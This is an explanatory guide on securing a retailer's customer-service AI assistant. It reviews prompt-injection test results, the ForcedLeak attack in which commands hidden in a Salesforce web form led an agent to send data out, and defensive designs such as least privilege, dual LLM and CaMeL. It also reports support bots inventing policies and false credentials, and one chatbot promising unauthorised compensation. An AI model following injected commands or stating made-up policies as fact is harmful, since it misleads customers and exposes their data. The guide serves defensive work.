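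| Stored attacks (Anthropic) | 1,804 attacks from competitions, chosen because they worked across models | Fable 5.1: 0.1% in one try, 1.0% within 15. Best model from another developer: 9.2% within 15; most others 24% to 53% |
| Coding, Shade (Anthropic) | Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios; 200 tries at each | Fable 5.1: 9.3% of tries, or 2.1% with detectors |
| Coding, stronger Shade (Anthropic) | As above, with longer and more varied training | Fable 5.1: 56.9% of tries, or 12.8% with detectors. Claude Opus 5: 90.9%, or 18.2% |

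Attack success rates for Fable 5.1 varied widely. In coding tasks, stored attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 tries, while an attacker trained on the scenarios succeeded in more than half of single tries. This is partly because Anthropic's safety filters passed many coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes came from answers by Opus 4.8, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Some attacks did, however, succeed against Opus 5 itself.

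These results don't predict how often attacks on a shop's assistant would succeed. Tests with stored attacks probably understate the danger, because a real attacker can try something new. That caveat applies to Fable 5.1's result for tool use, the setting most like customer service, which was 0.0% within 15 stored attacks. Tests with the trained attacker probably overstate the danger, because outsiders rarely know a company's set-up so well and risk detection with every attempt, although anyone can open an account with a retailer and practise on its assistant.

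The competition also allowed attackers only a single turn, whereas a customer can keep writing. VentureBeat reports that when Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, tried to make OpenAI's GPT-5.2 break its rules, its attempts succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns. The results suggest that attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying, although the test did not use indirect injections.

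A retailer should not use the coding figures to choose between suppliers either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another model tested with Shade, warns that comparisons between models need caution because the attacker trained against Claude models.

The Decoder's optimistic headline is based on a different test. In its July system card, Anthropic reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with ten tries at each. This good result was largely due to safeguards around the model, which included a detector for incoming text and a second program that blocked dangerous tool calls. Without the safeguards, 3.7% of tries succeeded. Even with them, a true success rate of about 0.2% could still have produced no successes, if the 1,290 tries were independent. In September, a similar test with the same kind of safeguards recorded one success against another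 Claude model. Anthropic runs these safeguards in its own products, so a retailer that connects a Claude model to its own software should not assume that it gets them.

### Why a low rate is not enough

If injection attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations contained an attempt, it would face 1,000 attempts in 100 days.

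Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that model, from late 2025, of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some targets apparently resist however often the attacker tries, so the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed against them.

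Dependence between attempts also helps the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries to find an attack that works may need only one or two to make it work again. The 0.1% figure measures the search for a working attack and is a poor guide to the losses after one is found.

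Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, sums up the view of security specialists as "99% is a failing grade." That standard suits an assistant that could empty an account, but it is too strict for one that can at worst pay a few £20 refunds. Cutting the success rate of attacks from 0.1% to 0.01% is still worthwhile, because an attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts, which takes longer and gives staff more failed attempts to notice in the logs.

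### ForcedLeak

In 2025 researchers found the pattern of the bank example in working sales software. On 28 July the security company Noma Security reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which it named ForcedLeak. Agentforce is a platform for building AI agents that use the customer records companies keep in Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 for the flaw. It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves submissions from a public website form as sales leads in the company's records.

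An attacker could hide commands in the form's large description field, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Apostol's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (2025) adds that the commands had no effect until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The agent could then send company data to an outside server. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists email addresses, information about deals in progress and historical records among the data at risk. None of these accounts describes an actual theft.

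Salesforce already had a list of web addresses that the agent could exchange data with. But one domain on the list had expired, so an attacker could have registered it and collected the data. Salesforce lacked an up-to-date check on where the agent's output could go.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had enforced a list of "Trusted URLs" for Agentforce and re-secured the expired domain by 8 September. Noma made the flaw public on 25 September. The URL list is a deterministic safeguard, but it doesn't stop the agent from following a command in a sales lead. An agent that could also change prices or delete records might still do damage inside the company.

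Willison called ForcedLeak an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and he considers the ability to send information out generally the easiest to remove. The retailer could do this by stripping links and images from its assistant's replies unless they point to its own website. That would protect customers' addresses but not the refund budget, because the assistant can issue a false refund without sending any data out.

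### People are confusable too

Fraudsters also deceive clerks with phishing emails and false invoices, but different people tend to fall for different things. In the competition, one template with minor changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model succeeded against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Switching to a second supplier may therefore give the retailer less protection than hiring a second clerk. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Phishing also reaches thousands of people at once and some always click, so the difference is one of degree.

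A clerk also has better evidence than a model of who is speaking. She gets her instructions from a manager she knows and finds the courier's note on a parcel, whereas the model receives both as text in the same sequence. The courier may lie to her about a delivery, but she is unlikely to mistake his note for an order from her employer.

An assistant that is easy to fool can still do useful work. Clerks can be deceived by false invoices, so companies check by calling the supplier on a number they already have. The retailer can build a similar check into its order system. Whenever the assistant changes a delivery address, ordinary code can text the phone number that was on the account before the conversation began.

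## Wrong answers and the firm's responsibility for them

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but an assistant can also harm a customer on its own by giving a false answer about a price, a right or a policy, which engineers call a hallucination. This can happen even when the assistant has no tools, as in the case of the customer who asked about ibuprofen.

### Why a model invents a policy

Suppose the hypothetical retailer accepts returns within 28 days, and a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp. If the deadline isn't in the text the model receives, the model still has to predict what follows "You can return it within". It has learned from the returns pages of many other shops, where 30 days is a common deadline, so "30" may be the most likely continuation. The answer would then read like a normal returns policy but be wrong for this shop. The model can also output "I don't know",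 but training towards answers that people rate highly tends to favour a confident reply.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching between devices logged them out. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a support email signed "Sam" said this was expected under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, and Sam was a bot. According to eWeek, the email claimed that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. The real cause seems to have been a software fault on slow connections, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

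The company was still investigating the fault when its cofounder apologised, so the bot almost certainly didn't have the right explanation. Asking why something happened prompts a bot to give a reason, and a security rule is a plausible reason for logging people out. Users soon reported cancelling their subscriptions. The company refunded the customer who reported the problem and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

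### What retrieval can and cannot do

The usual remedy is grounding, which means using retrieval to base answers on approved documents. The model is much more likely to produce "28" when it is given the retailer's returns page. The retailer can also change the deadline by editing the page, without retraining the model. The joint guidance of May 2026 recommends grounding to reduce hallucinations.

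The answer can still be wrong, because the search may find the page on bed linen when the customer is asking about a mattress, or an old page that nobody deleted. The model may also drop a condition, such as an exception for opened mattresses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that grounded agents may still draw on their internal knowledge, often without making this clear in the output. One sentence of a reply could therefore come from the retailer's policy and the next from what other shops usually do, and the customer couldn't tell them apart.

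A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, made this kind of error in April 2025. Somebody asked whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, although neither had completed specialist training. According to the company, the chatbot used only the company's own web pages and lists of common questions, which contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The website had described other doctors at the clinic as specialists, and the chatbot may have transferred the title from them to the directors, but nobody established the cause.

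The assistant can also give a wrong answer by using an accurate passage that doesn't cover the customer's situation. For example, a customer's lamp might stop working 29 days after delivery. The assistant might retrieve the 28-day policy for people who change their minds and tell her she is too late. But under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, she would normally have 30 days to reject faulty goods and get her money back.

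The joint guidance also recommends that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. A link helps a customer who follows it but doesn't prove that the page supports the answer. Ordinary code can check that a quotation matches the page word for word, but can't easily check that the model chose the right passage.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal decision on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada.

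Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

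Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee told him the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying for the discount afterwards. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for it within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

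Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including one in the Canadian legal magazine National Magazine, present the separate-entity theory as the airline's own argument, but in the decision it is Rivers's interpretation.

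He treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements, and found all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
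5. Moffatt lost money as a result, since Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

The decision is evidence about who pays for a chatbot's false answer, but not about how often language models give one. Air Canada never described how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. It may have been an older, scripted chatbot giving an answer that an employee had written in advance.

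The decision also does not bind the courts, because it is a small-claims decision. Law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, although he expected many similar cases. Rivers did not say what precautions would have been reasonable care. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a suitable term could have protected the airline.

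### Later rulings

A much higher court considered the question in the Aesthetify case. A consumer association sued Aesthetify, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. According to the German law firm Härting, the main holding was that a chatbot's answers count as the conduct of the business that uses it.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer. The court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit its answers. As proof, it noted that Aesthetify had stopped the false claims after the association complained, by adding an instruction to the chatbot's prompt and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. But Aesthetify had refused to give the association a binding promise not to repeat the claims, and the association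 went to court.

The court banned the claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The decision was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German cases as a possible trend towards strict liability, under which a company would be liable even if it had been careful. The German ban, which did not depend on proving fault, fits that description better than *Moffatt*, where the airline lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care. A careful company might still avoid paying damages under the Canadian reasoning. The law firm found no comparable US ruling as of June 2026.

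A Chinese court, by contrast, found the provider of a general-purpose chatbot not liable for a false answer. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that when Liang produced evidence against the claim, the chatbot offered compensation if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, but the court found that the provider had used accuracy measures common in the industry and warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Gowling WLG, a law firm, adds that neither side appealed and that the chatbot's promise to pay ¥100,000 did not bind its provider.

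Both the Canadian tribunal and the Hangzhou court refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person. The Canadian tribunal therefore treated the false answer as the airline's own, while the Hangzhou court concluded that nobody had made a valid promise. The difference makes some sense, because Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's rules to a paying customer, while the Chinese provider had no special knowledge of the university. A retailer's assistant that answers questions about the retailer's returns policy is much closer to the Air Canada case.

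Courts may sometimes hold companies liable for errors made by general-purpose systems too. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that AI summaries in search results were the search company's own content and that the company was directly liable for false statements in them about businesses (LG München I, 2026).

### Can the operator pass on the responsibility?

The case for holding the operator responsible is that it chose to use the assistant, benefits from it and can correct it. The operator also knows its own policies, and the customer is asking because she doesn't know them. The same arguments apply to a page on the operator's website, and a customer has no obvious reason to trust the assistant less than the page.

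Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another, even though the correct rule was one click away. A customer who has to read the returns page anyway also gains little by asking an assistant. An operator's objection that the customer could have checked is stronger when the answer is obviously absurd or the customer has provoked it. Somebody who spends an hour prompting the retailer's assistant until it offers a £900 phone for £1 can hardly claim to have relied on the offer in good faith.

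A disclaimer is a weaker defence for a shop than it was for the Chinese provider. A general warning such as "This assistant may make mistakes" doesn't help the customer work out which answer is false, although the shop could have found out. Aesthetify lost despite arguing that the public knows AI answers are unreliable and would also look at the doctors' accurate profiles. A specific warning, such as "Check the price at checkout before you pay", can be more effective because it directs the customer to a figure the retailer controls when she needs it.

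An outside company often builds the assistant, as one did for Aesthetify, but the customer has no contract with that company and usually doesn't know its name. The operator can negotiate compensation from its vendor for errors, and whether it succeeds is between the two businesses. DLA Piper warns that courts may not accept that a vendor alone is responsible for a chatbot's statements.

California restricted a related defence in AB 316, enacted in 2025. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A firm in California may therefore still be able to argue for reduced damages because the customer should have checked the answer.

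### Duties in the UK and the EU

The UK CMA's March 2026 guidance on consumer law tells businesses to answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately. An assistant can also mislead by omitting information, for instance by quoting the voluntary returns policy to the owner of a faulty lamp without mentioning her legal rights. A business that breaks the law may have to compensate customers as well as pay a fine.

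The guidance tells businesses to correct problems quickly, especially where an assistant deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. It also calls for a "human in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions. Its examples describe an experienced person regularly reviewing exchanges and complaints. For ordinary questions, this is a more realistic standard than having a person check every conversation, which a literal reading could require.

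The CMA says a business should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if knowing this might affect their decisions. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the Act, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A retailer can be the provider if it has an assistant developed and puts it into service under its own name. An AI-generated email signed "Sam" with no AI label would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

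Labelling lets customers decide how far to trust a reply and whether to ask for a person. It doesn't correct a false answer, and at least on the Hamm court's reasoning, it doesn't make the customer responsible for it.

### Which answers the retailer should fix in advance

The retailer can sort questions by how much harm a false answer could do and whether an approved answer exists.

| Customer's question | Treatment | How it works |
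|---|---|---|
| How much is this lamp? | Fixed | Code inserts the current price from the shop's database |
| How long do I have to return it? | Fixed | Separate approved texts cover a change of mind and faulty goods |
| Is there a discount code? | Fixed | Code lists current offers, or states that there are none |
| Which bulb does it take? | Retrieved and cited | The assistant answers from the product page and links to it |
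| How should I pack a mirror? | Retrieved and cited | The assistant summarises the packing guide and links to it |
| Why does your website keep logging me out? | Staff, unless the retailer has published an explanation | A known fault gets an approved notice |
| Can I return this late, because my mother died? | Staff | Somebody has to decide whether to make an exception |
| The lamp gave me an electric shock. What should I do? | Staff, urgently | Code first displays an approved safety warning |

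For a fixed answer, the model only chooses a label, such as "returns: faulty goods", and ordinary code displays the matching text. The model cannot change the return deadline in that text, but it can choose the wrong label. Each text should begin by stating which situation it covers, so that a customer with a broken lamp notices if she has received the rule for people who changed their minds. The code should send the approved text alone, because a sentence added by the model, such as "don't worry, you have plenty of time", could contradict it.

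Fixed text can also be wrong, and the false answer at Air Canada may have been an example. The retailer should make a named employee responsible for each text and display the same stored copy on the website and in the assistant. The returns page and the chat then show the same deadline, and one correction fixes both.

For retrieved answers, the software can pass the question to staff instead of letting the model answer when the search finds no sufficiently similar passage. This follows the joint guidance's advice that agents stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. The software should not rely only on the model's statement that it is sure, since that is also predicted text. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, so the retailer still has to measure error rates before release.

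These rules have drawbacks, since fixed answers sound stiff and a customer with two problems may get two blocks of text. The retailer could accept this for prices and legal rights, where a more natural reply adds little, and let the model write freely about topics such as lampshades.

Some false answers will still reach customers, and the retailer can decide in advance how to handle them. Air Canada had a screenshot of its chatbot's answer and admitted it was misleading, but still went to a tribunal over less than C$900. The retailer could let staff honour a mistaken answer up to £60 when the conversation shows the customer asked an ordinary question and relied on the reply. If one conversation in a thousand contained a false answer, and one in 50 of those led to a claim, the retailer would face 73 claims a year and pay at most £4,380.

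## What the assistant is permitted to read and change

In December 2025, David C made the NCSC's advice to design for the worst outcome more specific by telling developers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. An operator can apply this as a rule for granting permissions by connecting only tools whose worst possible use it could tolerate.

The hypothetical retailer fails this test. Because its look-up tool accepts any order number, an attacker with direct access to the tool could try the numbers one by one and, at one a second, copy the names and addresses from 86,400 orders a day. He could also use the address tool to redirect every parcel still in the warehouse, and the refund tool to refund every order on record.

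The worst-case rule ignores how likely an attack is. This is reasonable even though the best models resist nearly all the injections in some published tests, because an operator rarely knows how often attacks on its own assistant would succeed. The same permissions also determine the damage from a software bug, a compromised supplier or a stolen password. In 2025 and 2026, attackers got into hundreds of companies' sales records and thousands of Instagram accounts through customer-facing AI products, and a more resistant model probably wouldn't have prevented either breach.

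### Least privilege

The usual way to limit the worst case is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive access, a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They say organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. One likely reason is that a customer complains the same day if the assistant can't open an order, whereas excessive access causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

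An assistant may need far less access for its current task than for its whole job. The retailer's assistant needs the refund tool only in conversations about refunds, so ordinary code can leave the tool disconnected until the customer presses a button marked "return an item". Until then, as in the bank's read-only session, the assistant lacks the tool it would need to carry out a hidden command.

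### A stranger's complaint

The NCSC says a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that comes from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is easy to follow in an ordinary conversation, where the assistant may do only what the customer could do herself on the website. The Salesforce agent in the ForcedLeak case broke it by having access to the company's sales records while reading a web form submitted by a stranger.

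The rule is harder to apply when a stranger has a legitimate reason to write about someone else's account. Suppose a man who has never bought anything from the retailer emails to say a lamp for a Mrs Patel has arrived at his house, and copies the order number from the label. Somebody has to open her order to sort this out. The man has no right to see it, so under the rule a model that reads his email cannot open it either. If the retailer makes an exception, anyone who can email it may be able to give commands to a model with access to customers' orders.

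The retailer can get round this by dividing the work:

1. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with two fields, an order number and a type of complaint chosen from a fixed list.
2. Ordinary code checks that the number has eight digits and belongs to a real order, and that the complaint is on the list. It passes on nothing else.
3. A second model, which never receives the email, opens the order, checks its delivery status and starts an enquiry with the courier.
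4. The man receives a standard reply that contains nothing from Mrs Patel's order.

The joint guidance recommends a similar separation, with defined roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A command hidden in the email cannot get through, because the form holds only eight digits and a label. But the man could still lie by reporting a hundred other people's orders as misdelivered, and each form would look normal.

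Separating the two models keeps the man's words away from the tools but doesn't make his claim more trustworthy, so the second model should do only what the retailer would let any stranger trigger through a web form. It can start a courier enquiry, but it shouldn't send another lamp or pay a refund until Mrs Patel confirms the problem from her own account.

The form also loses some information. If he adds that the box is smoking, the form has no place for that unless the list includes a safety category. The list needs an "other" option that sends the original email to a member of staff.

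### One request, step by step

The simplest way to connect an assistant to a company's systems is through a service account, a login that belongs to a program and can often open every customer's records. The assistant can instead use the customer's own login. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture retailer whose chatbot can file returns and cancel orders. To stop one customer from returning another's order, the paper suggests asking the user for credentials when the model tries to act, or barring the model from other customers' data for the whole session.

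When a customer asks the hypothetical retailer where her lamp is, the second approach could work like this:

1. She logs in, and the login system creates a credential for this conversation. It identifies her and the assistant, lists the tools the assistant may use for her, and expires after 15 minutes.
2. The model produces a tool call with an order number. The model never receives the credential, so nobody can trick it into revealing it.
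3. The software that receives the call checks that the tool is on the assistant's allow list, attaches the credential and sends the request on.
4. The order system consults a policy decision point, a program that holds the retailer's access rules. It checks that the credential is still valid, that the order is hers and that she could do this herself.
5. The order system returns the record or refuses, and logs the customer, the assistant and the decision.

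If a hidden command makes the model ask for a different customer's order in the second step, the fourth step refuses it.

The credential names the assistant as well as the customer because the retailer may run several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, and want systems to refuse unregistered agents. If the customer assistant shared a key with the model that sorts emails, the retailer could not tell from the logs which of them had changed an address, and could not cut off one without stopping the other. A separate identity doesn't prevent misuse, though. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a trusted purchasing agent and uses it to approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the agent did approve them.

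The 15-minute limit follows the agencies' advice to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. The agencies also recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. This list gives little protection if the retailer approves a very broad tool, such as one that can run any database query. Even narrow tools can be harmful in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only search for and move files, and point out that an injected command could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

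Customers who buy as guests have no login, so code could send a one-time link to the email address on the order. Clicking it would open a session for that order alone. Some people will find this tedious when they only want to know the delivery date.

### Permissions checked only once

The support-ticket scenario in the joint guidance depends on a permission that nobody rechecked. The retailer could end up in the same position if it bought an add-on that books delivery slots and gave it access to every account tool to make installation easier. The add-on needs only an order number, a postcode and a list of free slots.

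On Monday the system starts up, checks the add-on's permissions and stores the answer, "allowed", to save time later. On Thursday an attacker breaks into the add-on supplier's computers. Requests to change customers' details then arrive through the add-on, and the system accepts them because it relies on the stored answer. As in the agencies' scenario, the attacker then reaches the agents for billing and refunds, because little separates them from the rest of the system.

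According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the system should have verified each request to use the sensitive account functions. Those checks would catch changes since Monday, such as a permission that the retailer has withdrawn or a parcel that has left the warehouse. But if the retailer's policy was too broad from the start and still gave the add-on every account tool, a new check on Thursday would also allow the request. The retailer also has to limit the add-on to delivery slots, and make the refund agent require a valid customer credential from every caller, including the retailer's other agents.

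Frequent checks put little load on the system. At two tool calls per conversation, the assistant would need 20,000 checks a day, or about one every four seconds. But every tool now depends on the policy decision point. If it breaks down, the tools should refuse all requests, and the assistant can answer only general questions.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 attackers used an AI sales product's access to steal data from many companies at once. The product was Salesloft's Drift, which CyberScoop describes as an AI chat agent for sales and leads. Companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another on someone's behalf without knowing the password. Instead, the program holds an access token, a string of characters that the other system accepts as proof of permission.

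Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that a group used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself, and because they had the tokens, they did not need to trick a chatbot.

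The tokens gave access to records of customer accounts, sales opportunities, support cases and the companies' own Salesforce users. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the group mainly wanted credentials, because it searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other companies' cloud services. A support case can easily contain a password that someone pasted in while asking for help. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that a stolen OAuth token can give lasting access without a password or a second login check.

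Narrower access would probably have prevented much of this. A sales chat agent has to save new leads and may have to check whether a visitor is already a customer. It probably doesn't need a list of staff or up to 10,000 support cases in one query, both of which the attackers requested. A token that could only create leads would have let them fill a company's records with junk but not export those records.

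The same theft shows the effect of a tighter limit. The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the attackers could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same companies.

Rapid7 reports that the attackers also took refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Limiting access tokens to one hour, for example, would therefore have helped little, because the attackers could have kept renewing them. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the attackers' access to Salesforce on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. A retailer should therefore know which products hold such tokens and be able to revoke them within minutes. In September 2026 the US standards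 agency published final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, announced in NIST (2026).

### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

A support system at Meta, which owns Instagram, gave people control of accounts that were not theirs. Meta had introduced an AI-assisted tool for users who could no longer log in. When someone requested a password reset, the system could send the link to whatever email address they supplied, even if that address had never been linked to the account. The recipient could then take over the account unless its owner had switched on two-factor authentication, an extra login check such as a code from a phone.

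Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to a legal filing cited in Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). The takeovers began around 17 April 2026, and Meta found the flaw on 31 May (Help Net Security, *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, 2026). The number of victims may be lower than 20,225, because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners (SecurityWeek, *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*). Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times figure of about 34,000 affected users, but only about 20,000 of them had their accounts compromised.

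Meta said that the tool "worked properly" and blamed a separate piece of code that failed to compare the supplied address with the one on file. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls the attack both a prompt injection and a confused deputy. If Meta's account is right, only "confused deputy" fits. The attackers asked for a password reset, which the tool was meant to provide, so even a model that nobody could mislead would have passed the request on. Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug, but under either explanation, code outside the model has to check the address. Meta promised to fix that check before relaunching the tool.

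A deterministic safeguard is only useful if it covers every route the assistant can take. Meta may well have compared addresses elsewhere, but the route open to the assistant lacked a working check. An operator can look for such gaps by sending each tool requests it should reject, without going through the model.

Account recovery is also the one job the assistant cannot do through the customer's login, because she has lost it. The retailer could build a reset tool that takes only the account name and sends the link to the email address already on file, so that neither the customer nor the model could choose another address. A customer who has also lost access to that mailbox would still have to prove her identity to a member of staff, which is slower, even though companies build recovery assistants for people like her.

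### NIST's work on agent identity

Most of these controls are older than language models, and NIST is trying to adapt them to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in February, proposed a project on the subject. It drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten tenets.

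According to Biometric Update's summary of the tenets, an agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several of the tenets together.

Much of this repeats the joint guidance of May. For a buyer, the most useful addition is NIST's acknowledgement that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. A retailer that asks its software vendor for all ten may find no product that meets them. It would do better to insist first on the two that most limit the worst possible damage: access restricted to the customer's own account, and credentials that the retailer can revoke. NIST plans a detailed practice guide. Searches for it may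 need the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which the agency now uses instead of "AI" because of an executive order of September 2026.

### Designs that contain a misled model

Even with narrow permissions, a misled model can misuse the tools it has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs to prevent this, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

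In the strictest design, the action selector, the model matches the customer's message to one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results. If a customer writes that she has moved house, the model selects "open the address form" and ordinary code does the rest. Text in the results, such as a courier's note, never reaches the model. The drawback is that the assistant refuses any request its developers did not foresee.

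Under plan-then-execute, the model lists the tool calls it will make before it reads any outside data, and the surrounding code blocks any other call. If a customer asks "where is my lamp?", the plan is to look up the order and reply. If the courier's note contains a command to pay a refund, the code blocks the refund because it is not in the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to this design, adds a check of the plan against fixed security policies before any of it runs, and treats the plan as unchangeable from then on. The courier's note can still distort the reply, for example by adding a link to a fraudulent website. The design also works poorly when the next step depends on what the last one found, as when a customer wants her lamp redirected if it is still in the warehouse and cancelled if it isn't.

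The division of labour for Mrs Patel's lamp is a simple case of the dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model can use tools but never sees that text. If the quarantined model finds a phone number in an email, the privileged model receives only a placeholder, such as `$PHONE`, and ordinary software inserts the real number when it calls the tool. A related design gives each document to a separate isolated model. If the retailer wants to know which of 200 reviews mention broken glass, each model answers yes or no for one review, so a malicious review can falsify only that answer.

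The remaining two designs deal with different problems. Context minimisation is aimed at the customer's own messages. The software deletes her message once the model has turned it into a query, so that a demand for a huge discount cannot influence the wording of the quote. In code-then-execute, the model writes a short program, and the program then handles the data. The lamp that may or may not have left the warehouse becomes straightforward:

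`if status(order) == "in warehouse": redirect(order) else: cancel(order)`

The best-known system of this last kind is CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. David C counts it among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. A privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks that record against security rules before every tool call. The retailer could require that a delivery address come from the customer. If the program then took an address from a courier's note and passed it to the address tool, CaMeL would block the call, however convincing the note was.

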